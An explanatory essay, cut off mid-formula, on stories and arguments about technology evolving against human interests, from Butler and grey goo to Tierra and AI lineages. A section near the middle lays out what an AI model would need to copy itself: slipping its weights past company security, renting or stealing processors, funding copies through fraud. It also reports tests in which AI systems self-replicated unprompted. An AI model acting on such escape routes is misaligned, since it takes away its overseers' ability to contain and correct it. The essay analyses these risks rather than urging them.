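# Dystopian techno-evolution: stories and arguments about technology evolving against human interests

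## What the scenarios claim and what evolution requires

Dystopian techno-evolution is a family of scenarios, developed by novelists, scientists and philosophers, in which technologies evolve until they harm the people who built them. Techno-evolution here means cumulative change in technologies over generations, whether people choose the variants or the machines reproduce by themselves. The English writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers were still arguing about the idea in 2026.

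In these scenarios the harm comes from machines that both multiply and change, which sets them apart from other stories about dangerous machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots revolt because of a single design decision. A factory scientist gives some of them feelings such as pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise their masters. Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice comes closer. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the spell that stops it and splits it with an axe, but both halves get up and carry on. Goethe's brooms never change as they multiply, so the philosopher Maarten Boudry adds natural selection when he retells the fable in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In his version, the copies best at evading destruction leave more copies, and the survivors get harder and harder to remove.

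### Two senses of evolution

People often say that cars or telephones "evolve", loosely meaning that engineers and buyers keep some designs and drop others. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem developed this broad sense at length in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which compares the history of machines with the history of species. A new kind of machine, like a new kind of animal, tends to start out feeble and to resemble its predecessors. The first automobile looked like a coach, and the first airplane could barely leave the ground. Once a design is established, it branches, as the car did into buses, bulldozers and tanks. The members of a threatened line may grow larger before it dies out, and Lem compared the last zeppelins of the 1930s to the giant dinosaurs. He also likened the peacock's tail to chrome trim, which pleases buyers but does not improve the engine.

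Lem's list of differences between biological and technical evolution is more relevant to the dystopian question. People drive technical evolution, and they can look ahead. Biological evolution makes only changes that are immediately useful, whereas an engineer can stop a faulty machine and redesign it from scratch. Theory widens this difference by reducing the need for trial and error. German engineers in the Second World War found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing models in a wind tunnel, and Lem observed that the right formula would have made the models unnecessary.

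Human choice at every step still does not guarantee a good result. Lem thought that nobody had programmed the overall direction of technology, before or after the Industrial Revolution. He asked whether people cause technology or technology causes people, and never quite settled the question. *Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013), an article on the book in *Science Fiction Studies*, treats his ambivalence about how technology relates to biology as a strength.

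In the strict sense of techno-evolution, machines themselves reproduce, vary and undergo selection. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described this in a talk at Cambridge in about 1867. Tiziano Raffaelli first brought the text to print in 1994, and *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes the key passage. Marshall imagined a mechanical device that learned by tightening bands between wheels that moved together. Such a machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental variations, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Natural selection would then be fully at work, since it "involves only purely mechanical agencies". The steady improvement of cars is poor evidence for this kind of evolution because people choose which car designs to keep, but popular arguments easily confuse the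 two.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a standard test for the strict sense. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. In slightly simplified form:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their traits.
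- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differences in fitness: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment. Selection is the process by which some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version in which Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient.

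The list does not include genes, because any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do. It does not include scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and selection still occurs if one divides faster than the other.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Take 100 machines, one of variant A and 99 of variant B. A's numbers grow by 10% per generation and B's by 5%. Each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, so after *t* generations

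A/B = (1/99) × (1.10/1.05)^*t*.

A makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 generations. At generation 50, A is still under 10% of the total, but by generation 198 it is 99%. B keeps growing throughout, from 99 to about 12,400 by generation 99. Neither variant attacks the other, and no human or machine intends the outcome. A's advantage could be almost anything, such as a lower price, a friendlier manner, or being hard for users to uninstall.

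The result does depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate. With a certain inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. At these rates, a mutant that began as 1% of the mixture would reach half in about 26 minutes with the inhibitor, but would stay at 1% without it.

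### A factory product and a computer virus

Cars technically meet Lewontin's three conditions, since models differ, next year's model draws on this year's plans, and buyers keep some lines in production while others disappear. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that many forms of market competition meet them too. But cars don't make other cars; factories do, and their owners decide how many. Designers also copy features from rival firms, so a car's design can descend from several lines. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat the three conditions as a minimum and borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from paradigmatic cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. Copying between lines, large leaps in design and, above all, foresight push a process toward the marginal end.

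A computer virus, by contrast, copies itself on machines whose owners do not want it there, and some viruses spread much further than others. Most of them lack a source of variation, which is why Boudry and Friederich count them as marginal too. Living cells copy DNA with at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs per generation, but across whole genomes and large populations this produces enough variation for evolution. When a virus's digital copies are exact, selection among them has no differences to act on, and a new strain appears only when a programmer writes one.

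### How a learned system is made, and what it inherits

A line of AI models is harder to classify, because training determines most of what it passes on. A learned system is an AI system that gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters.

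Training typically starts from random values. A program feeds the network examples and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Finally it shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

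where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. With one parameter and a loss of (θ − 3)², a start at θ = 0 gives a gradient of −6. A step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.6, the next update moves it to 1.08, and further updates bring it close to 3. A real training run does the same thing to billions of parameters at once, over and over.

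Developers first train a model on broad data, a long stage called pretraining. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning creates lineages, in which each new model is derived from an earlier one and inherits its traits. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formalises this as a tree with a pretrained model at the root. Every other model has exactly one parent, whose parameters were the starting point for its training.

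This kind of heredity is stronger than an animal's because a child model begins with everything its parent learned. Biological organisms cannot pass on acquired traits in this way, as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers some two million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. It uses the models' published descriptions to trace traits between relatives, and finds that models of the same family resemble one another significantly. Models also differ in fitness, since developers derive many descendants from some and none from others.

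So a model line has all three of Lewontin's ingredients, but at present people do the copying. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. When a company trains a new model from scratch, the model inherits no parameters, only code, data and know-how, some of it from competitors.

### Why training is different from selection

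Lewontin's conditions do not hold within a single training run, because there is only one network and each update overwrites the previous version. The network has no offspring, so there are no copying rates to compare.

*Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* describes a program that adjusts a small network by mutation and selection. The program adds a random increment to every connection to make one altered version, and reverses the signs of the increments to make a second. It runs the original and both altered versions on a stretch of 100 symbols, keeps whichever has the lowest error, and repeats until the error is small enough. The researchers chose the error measure that determines which version survives. Gradient descent needs no trial versions because it calculates the direction in which to change each connection.

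The distinction affects what kind of harm to expect. Selection among reproducing lineages favours any trait that increases the number of copies, including traits nobody thought to measure, such as being hard to delete. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, so it reinforces resistance to deletion only if that resistance lowers the loss or accompanies something that does. Training can still produce dangerous behaviour, because the loss is only a stand-in for what people want, but a badly behaved trained model is not by itself a sign that Darwinian evolution has begun.

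Selection can also act on the products of training. Developers train several models, drop some, release others and fine-tune the ones that did well.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and much of the present disagreement is about that. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and no person controls reproduction.

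Boudry and Friederich had already made much the same distinction using terms from farming. People have domesticated an animal when they decide which individuals breed, and the animal becomes feral when it regains control of its own breeding. By extension, a feral AI is a lineage that has left a breeder scenario and reproduces without human supervision.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious dogs as well as meek ones, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would be a breeder too. The boundary of domestication is also blurry, since most house cats live with people but choose their own mates. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but object that regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds. Their objection seems right, because a company's software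 agents that launch copies of themselves, on servers the company pays for and could switch off, fit neither definition neatly.

Early fiction mostly leaves out human control over the machines' reproduction. Among the works that Taylor and Dorin reviewed, only Čapek's *R.U.R.* deals with it at any length. In the play, the besieged humans hold the only copy of the formula for making robots, and without it the robots will die out.

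### From 1844 to 2026

Benjamin Disraeli, the future British prime minister, wrote of "machines making machines" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Butler combined the ideas of machine reproduction and evolution in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper and developed them in *Erewhon* (1872), and George Eliot took them up in 1879. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about human dependence on machinery. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined space habitats that reproduce and compete for sunlight, and S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* described machines that design their own offspring, as did John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) and Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953). In Anatoly Dneprov's Russian story *Crabs on the Island* (1958), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises, self-copying robots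 compete until one of them kills their inventor. In Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), tiny machines on another planet have outlasted larger ones. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI over humans. Boudry and Friederich disputed the argument, and by July 2026 the debate had reached PNAS, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their own warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

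### Five mechanisms

The scenarios rely on five mechanisms, alone or in combination:

1. Machines copy themselves without human help, which takes people out of reproduction altogether.
2. People keep control of reproduction but select for the wrong trait, because the proxy they use, a measurable criterion, comes apart from what they want.
3. Machines enter an arms race with rival machines, or with the people trying to restrain them, and each side's improvements become selection pressure on the other.
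4. Machines design their successors, so that new variants come neither from accident nor from human engineers.
5. People lose their place gradually, through dependence on machines and competition among the firms and states that use them. This can happen even if no machine ever reproduces by itself.

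## Machines that copy themselves without human help

To reproduce without people, a machine has to hold instructions for making itself, gather materials and energy, and build a copy that carries the same instructions. If the instructions sometimes change and the changed copy still works, later copies inherit the change and selection can act on it. Several of the best-known scenarios don't involve evolution, since a machine could do enormous damage just by making exact copies of itself.

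### The parts of a replicator

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself by using its instructions twice. The machine first follows them to build everything in the new machine except the instructions. It then copies them symbol by symbol, without interpreting them, and puts the copy into the new machine. The instructions therefore don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way. Under this scheme, a machine's descendants inherit changes to its instructions but not damage to its other parts, such as a worn gear.

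In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, the engineer K. Eric Drexler listed the parts of a microscopic self-replicating machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The central part, the assembler, is a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that bonds molecules onto an unfinished structure. The instruction tape is a long molecule with bumps along it, and a reader turns the pattern of bumps into movements of the arm. Ordinary chemicals supply material and energy, but the replicator needs further machinery to process them. The tape describes the assembler, the reader and the rest of the machinery, and the replicator also copies the tape.

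Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a machine that contains all the equipment needed to build a device like itself, along with the instructions and the means of interpreting them. A machine that lacks any of these needs outside help to reproduce.

When *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the field, nobody had built a physical robot that both passed this test and evolved. No 3D printer could make a whole robot, including its processor, battery, sensors and motors. The most advanced laboratories printed the body parts and used industrial arms to fit ready-made components into them. A set of robotic cubes had built replicas of itself in 2005, but the replicas were identical, so selection had no variation to act on.

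### Control of the instructions in three stories

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an island factory has made hundreds of thousands of robots using a secret formula. Robots do most of the factory work, so they already have the equipment, materials and energy to make more robots. They lack only the instructions in the formula, so Taylor and Dorin read the climax as a fight over the robots' DNA.

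Helena, the factory director's wife, burns the formula in the hope that ending production will end the economic and political collapse outside. The robots then storm the factory and kill everyone but Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. In a speech quoted in *RUR*, an online guide to the play, their leader promises to "build a thousand steam-powered mothers". But without the formula, the machines produce only lumps of flesh. Alquist tells the robots that they must breed like animals if they want to live, and at the end of the play two of them fall in love.

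Eiben and colleagues propose a facility much like Rossum's factory as a safety measure. Robots would reproduce only there, so people could count them, test the newborn ones and shut down production in an emergency. This would limit future numbers but do nothing about the robots already at large. In the play, Helena's fire does stop the robots from reproducing, but by then there are enough of them to kill everybody.

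Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) begins after people have lost control of a network of automatic factories. The network, hardened to survive a world war, keeps delivering goods after the war has ended, and the survivors have no way to tell it to stop. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, one character explains that each factory has a fixed territory "but the network itself is unbounded".

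The survivors wreck a delivery, and the network sends an identical replacement. They then complain that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a phrase they chose because no checklist could cover it. A humanoid machine comes to investigate but cannot understand their request to shut the network down, so they trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins they find a hidden level still working and shooting out metal seeds, each able to grow into a miniature factory. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that Dick may have drawn on von Neumann's theory. Unlike the machines in his earlier *Second Variety*, the factories do not need to mutate, and they keep carrying out their original task after the reason for it has gone.

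The machines in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) also pass changes on to their copies. A company in the Nevada desert makes swarms of microscopic cameras for the military, and some escape through a vent. Bacteria carried by the swarms make more cameras, and software modelled on predators coordinates the swarms' movements. Each generation is more capable than the last, and within about a week the swarms are hunting people.

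That timetable is too short for ordinary selection. In the earlier example of two machine variants growing at 10% and 5% per generation, the faster one needed about 99 generations to rise from 1% of the population to half. At three hours per generation, that takes about twelve days, and it only spreads one advantage that already existed. Crichton's swarms change faster because their software learns during a swarm's lifetime and passes on the results, so the scenario depends much more on learning than on mutation.

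### Grey goo

Drexler's arithmetic shows how much exact copying can do alone. The parts of his replicator came to less than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms per second needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy, about as long as a fast bacterium takes to divide. Each copy then starts building too, so after *t* seconds the number of replicators is

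N = 2^(*t*/1000).

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 69 billion. The first replicator working alone would have built 36 copies.

At that point, all 69 billion replicators together weigh only 1.4 milligrams, if their atoms are carbon and each replicator weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms. Their total mass reaches a ton after about 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 38. Drexler gave these times as less than one day and less than two, and added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. Such growth is invisible for most of its course and then becomes overwhelming in a few hours, which leaves little time to respond.

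In a later chapter, Drexler considered what replicators might do if they were loose in the environment. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was a reminder of how dull they might be. High fitness doesn't imply value, so a replicator could beat every living thing at reproduction and still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

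### Freitas's limits

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first systematic attempt to calculate how fast such replicators could consume the living world, a process Freitas named ecophagy. He began with a smaller machine than Drexler's, made of 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. Before adding other constraints, he calculated that the descendants of one such machine would convert all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

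Distance limits how quickly self-copying particles could spread. Wind would carry them at perhaps 10 metres per second, so a swarm released at a single point would need about a month to cover the globe. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced points would cut this to 40 minutes. An accident would probably begin in one place, so distance offers much better protection against accidents than against a planned attack.

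Replicators are also limited by food. Rock holds hardly any usable energy, whereas living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, so the threat is to life on the surface and not to the Earth's crust. But the published designs contain up to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2% in the human body, and a replicator feeding on living matter might take some 40 times longer to copy itself while it collected enough. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk came from simpler machines that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt, which vehicles would spread around the world.

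The tightest constraint in his analysis is heat. Building molecular machinery wastes energy, and Freitas used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram for designs that make no special effort to save it. In his model the Earth sheds this heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. If the surface is to stay at or below a temperature T, the last doubling of the swarm takes at least

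*t* = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

E is the waste heat from that doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε how well the surface radiates (0.97 here), σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P the incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10^17 watts. In this simple model, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, or 4°C warmer, the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10^17 watts, which leaves 10^16 watts for the replicators' waste heat. Radiating the replicators' 5 × 10^23 or so joules at that rate takes about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months.

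A swarm that tolerates more warming can finish sooner, as Freitas's figures for the last doubling show:

| Surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | about 4 months | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | about 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 373 K (100°C) | about 12 days | 17 minutes |

With 100-second copying and a ceiling of 300 kelvin, heat would start to slow the swarm when it had reached only 0.001% of the mass of living things, about 17 doublings before it equaled that mass. A swarm that ate very slowly to avoid detection would have to contend with regrowth, which Freitas estimated could replace between 0.4% and 10% of global biomass a year.

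The argument is weakest in the right-hand column. Drexler thought that near-reversible chemistry might in theory waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case heat would offer little protection. Freitas knew of no design that came close. Peter McCluskey separately objected that goo can kill plants and animals without converting them into more goo, so the relevant quantity is the least energy needed to disable living things. He thought destruction could then spread about ten times faster than the heat analysis suggests. He also doubted the paper's implication that detection is the hard part, and compared the problem to AIDS and to wildfires, which are usually easy to locate but hard to put out.

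Both objections affect how long a disaster would take, but neither makes one more likely to start. Freitas was more reassuring about that risk. He expected that building a machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort, and he thought one was very unlikely to appear by accident alone. But he allowed that people might produce one through experiments with artificial life.

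### Drexler's retreat

By 2004 Drexler no longer considered grey goo a useful warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves. Fixed tools in a factory are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator would require. University of Toronto Magazine reports their further point that natural chemicals are too varied for one machine to feed on everything, since digesting a dandelion takes different equipment from digesting a lion.

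Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still thought he had been right to discuss risks in 1986, but wished he had used a less catchy name, and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had started earlier to describe the technology as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

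Press coverage overstated this by treating it as a refutation. Drexler wrote that no physical law forbids runaway replication. His argument is about incentives, and it applies to people who want to manufacture things cheaply, not to people who want a weapon. Jacobstein, writing two years later, acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated group could engineer a replicator able to spread in nature, though with considerable difficulty. Drexler now saw the chief danger in what people would choose to do with powerful technology under economic and military competition.

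### Replicators that cannot mutate

Engineers can make replicators depend on something that people control. In a broadcast architecture, the machines carry no instructions of their own and must receive them by encrypted transmission. In a vitamin architecture, they need a fuel or substance that nature does not supply. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes self-replicating machines on the Moon that would need sodium and chlorine from Earth. Both are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth could halt replication by withholding them.

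Such controls work only as long as the machines need the vitamin. A mutant that could do without it would have an enormous advantage, so the designers also need to prevent mutation. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, published guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft. The guidelines advise encrypting a self-replicating device's description of itself so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

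In an unencrypted blueprint, one wrong symbol typically alters one part. Most alterations do harm or make no difference, but occasionally one helps, and selection preserves it. Suitable encryption prevents these small changes, because one wrong symbol turns a long stretch of the decrypted blueprint into gibberish, which almost never describes a working machine.

To illustrate how strong this protection could be, suppose one error scrambles 128 bits, the block size of a common modern cipher, and a million different versions of those 128 bits would give a working replicator. A faulty copy then works with probability 10^6/2^128, or about 3 × 10^-33. All the carbon in the biosphere would make roughly 6 × 10^31 replicators of Drexler's size. If that many copies each contained one error, the expected number of working mutants would be about 0.2.

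The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that encryption could make nanotechnological replicators "evolution-proof", but he objected that copying errors are only one source of new variants. In a future population of uploads, which are human minds running as software, each copy could be checked against the original before it ran. Even with perfect copying, the uploads could still change. They might exchange mental modules and get combinations whose behaviour nobody predicted, add new abilities, or learn and mature into something their makers did not intend. To prevent all this, a society would have to forbid experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thought such a static world undesirable in itself.

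He added that mutation is unnecessary if the first population already varies. If a few of the original uploads care only about multiplying, exact copying will preserve that trait and their descendants will come to dominate.

The strength of the objection depends on the machine. Bostrom's other routes mostly don't apply to a replicator that does one job and learns nothing, and encryption might well be enough for it. The lunar proposal seems to reflect this difference. Besides error-correcting codes, it calls for fixed neural weights, so that the machines cannot learn while in use, and it bans communication between replicators. Each of these restrictions also makes the machines less useful.

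### Tierra

In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a program that simulated a computer whose memory held a population of small self-copying programs. He designed its machine language so that mutations would often leave a program able to run. The language had only 32 instructions, and programs located other pieces of code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using exact addresses, which a mutation would easily have broken.

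Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, requested a block of free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. Tierra occasionally flipped random bits in stored programs and during copying. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Ray set no target for the programs to meet, and those that copied themselves quickly and avoided deletion became common.

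Shorter programs soon appeared, since they took less time to copy. One kind was only 45 instructions long and had lost the section that does the copying. It survived because its search for that section continued into a neighbour's memory, where it found and used the neighbour's version. Ray called these programs parasites. They could not reproduce without hosts, so they became rare whenever hosts did. The parasites could not use some of the hosts that evolved later.

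Hyper-parasites evolved later and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's share of processor time went into making hyper-parasites. Once the hyper-parasites had driven out the parasites, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by using one another's code. Cheats then evolved that exploited the groups.

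Ray did not plan any of this. Tierra is good evidence that parasitism can arise from copying, mutation and limited space alone, even if the replicators have no intelligence. It is weaker evidence about how far such evolution goes. The programs evolved ingenious ways to copy themselves and exploit one another, but they never did anything else and did not keep growing more complex.

Tierra's programs also stayed inside Ray's simulator, and would have done so even if they had been harmful and nobody had been watching them. No physical processor used their machine language, so a Tierran program copied onto an ordinary computer would have been inert data. The language had no instruction for opening a file or sending a message over a network. Mutation could rearrange the 32 instructions in any order, but it could not add new ones or alter the simulator that carried them out.

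### What an AI model needs to copy itself

A trained model consists mainly of its parameters, also called weights, stored in files. Copying them involves no mining, chemistry or assembly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in 800 seconds, slightly less time than Drexler allowed for his replicator to copy itself. Drexler's point about incentives is not very reassuring here, because developers want software that is easy to copy and have already built the networks that carry it.

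A model with internet access can download its own weights if its developer has published them. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers. A model's tools normally run on separate machines, so it may be able to write and run programs without having access to its weights. To copy itself, it would have to get through the company's internal security and then send out a terabyte of data without anyone noticing or blocking the transfer.

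Hardware is harder to get than the files. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, because running the model takes additional memory. A model could rent the processors if it had an account and a way to pay, or it could break into someone else's machines. A small model of 8 billion parameters fits on a good laptop, so it could run almost anywhere, but it would be less able to earn money or defeat security.

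Money limits growth much as heat does in Freitas's analysis. If each copy needs 16 processors at $3 an hour each, one copy costs $1,152 a day. After ten doublings, 1,024 copies occupy 16,384 processors and cost about $1.2 million a day. A model could try to earn this money through online work or obtain it by fraud, but the amount it needs doubles each time the number of copies does. It could avoid the expense by stealing computing time, but the owners of the machines would then have a reason to look for whatever is using them.

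Finally, the model needs the passwords, permissions and network connections to put the files on a new machine and keep them running. With just an account, it can skip most of this by opening more sessions with the service that already hosts it. But this doesn't copy its weights, and the company can end every session at once.

Even a model that met all these requirements would not be an autonomous replicator by Jacobstein's definition, because it could copy its instructions but could not build the processors that run them. In that respect it is more like a computer virus than grey goo. Advanced chips work like the vitamin in a vitamin architecture, because they do not occur in nature and people control the factories that make them. But this control is looser than the lunar engineers had in mind, because data centres rent processors to the public.

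Müller and colleagues cite tests from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could make evolution possible. The copies would be identical, like exact copies of a computer virus, so selection would have no differences to act on until some of them were trained further, or kept their own notes and instructions and passed them to the next copy.

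## Selection that rewards the wrong trait

People who decide which machines reproduce can still breed something they did not want. They have to choose by a measurable proxy, such as a test score or the outcome of a fight. Selection then favours every trait that improves the result, including traits that do nothing for the real purpose or work against it. In two stories about breeders, written fifty years apart, the breeding goes wrong in different ways.

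### Crabs on the Island

In Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), a military engineer called Cookling and the narrator, a lieutenant called Bud, land on a small equatorial island with ten crates. Cookling says they have come "to test Darwin's theory." Most of the crates hold bars of iron, copper and zinc, which the two men leave in heaps around the island. The last crate holds a metal crab that weighs about ten pounds.

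The crab runs on sunlight. It cuts metal with an electric arc, shapes the pieces into parts inside its mouth and assembles a new crab on a platform under its belly. By the second evening there are eight crabs. Cookling explains that he wants to use them for sabotage. Released secretly in enemy territory, they would turn tanks, guns and aircraft into more crabs. He expects more than ten million within ten days, made from 30,000 tonnes of metal. If their number multiplies by eight each day, as he assumes, it passes ten million on the eighth day. Bud objects that the crabs would eventually crawl home and eat their own side's metal. Cookling replies that a code could switch them off at the border.

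This first crab is only a prototype. Cookling wants later models to be simpler, tougher, more mobile, faster at copying themselves and more sensitive to metal. In Dneprov's story, he does not plan to redesign the crab himself, because he expects selection to improve it. Each crab checks its offspring against its own body instead of the original design, so small errors build up from copy to copy. When the loose metal runs out, the crabs will have to take one another apart, and Cookling assumes that the best will survive.

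The metal does run out, but the crabs only wander until Cookling throws four bars of cobalt among them. He has built them so that even a trace of cobalt makes them attack each other. At first the fighting gives him what he wants. The new crabs are small, fast and fierce, and larger mirrors let them run directly on sunlight. When the sun goes down, the small crabs stop because they have no batteries, and slow machines nearly half the height of a man come and eat them. Cookling frowns, because a big, slow crab is a poor weapon for sabotage.

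The shortage of metal caused the change. Enemy country would be full of metal, so a crab that copied itself quickly would leave the most descendants there. On the island, the only metal left was inside other crabs, so the crabs that survived were those that could overpower their rivals and keep working after dark. Larger crabs also used up more of the metal. A crab ten times as long as the original, with the same proportions, contains a thousand times as much metal, and by the end Bud sees only a few giants.

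Cookling dies because of the same search for metal. Sensitivity to metal was one of the improvements he had asked for. One night the crabs chase him into the sea up to his chin but ignore Bud. Bud wonders whether they have evolved a hatred of people, but rejects the idea because they would have attacked him too. The next day a crab taller than a man, with a mouth that takes up almost half its body, picks Cookling up by the neck. Bud only then remembers that Cookling has metal teeth. Bud smashes the crab's mirror, but the arc jumps to Cookling's head and kills him.

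While he waits for the ship, Bud decides that the crabs could have done useful work, such as mining, if somebody had steered their evolution properly. Cookling had less control than a breeder normally does, because he set the conditions and supplied the cobalt but never chose which crabs reproduced. When the captain asks whether to bring the giant machine on the beach aboard, Bud sees no need. Schlock Value's *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) offers two readings, either that the crabs will find their own way off the island or that Bud is abandoning a failed experiment.

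### Crystal Nights

The breeder in Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff, has much firmer control. He owns a processor far faster than anyone else's and uses it to run Sapphire, a simulated world of crab-like creatures called Phites. He hopes to evolve minds that will help him beat rival AI builders and then make him immortal. When he tries to recruit the AI researcher Julie Dehghani, he assures her that the creatures will be happy and grateful, because "We can select for those traits." She refuses to take part in so much suffering and warns him of "a bit of a trade-off" between brilliance and devotion.

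Cliff then selects for intelligence. When one species learns to dissect a living rival and copy its organs, he keeps those two species and erases ten million other Phites. Later he creates famines in which the only food left is hard to reach, catch or prepare. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve before the survivors develop language. Their conversations include grief, which moves Cliff to stop the deaths. He also ends births to save room. Without births he can no longer breed for gratitude, so he relies on software called the Thought Police, which spreads some ideas among the Phites and suppresses others.

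Cliff loses control in stages. The Thought Police encourage the Phites to improve their own brains, and the improved Phites adopt a language that Cliff's software cannot translate. He freezes Sapphire for six months while linguists try and fail to decipher it. Afraid of losing his lead, he restarts Sapphire and relies on simplified reports from the Phites. He then gives them laboratory equipment in the real world. Within about a day they have overtaken his physicists, created a small universe and escaped into it, taking the processors with them. The burst of energy burns 60% of Cliff's body.

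Cookling's island tested for the wrong trait. Cliff's famines successfully selected for a trait he wanted, but he wrongly assumed that gratitude would come with it. In hospital he feels betrayed, though he had never tested for gratitude and no Phite had ever survived because of it.

### How far to trust a high score

Both breeders selected on a proxy, and a simple model shows how misleading that can be. Suppose each variant has a score

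S = V + E,

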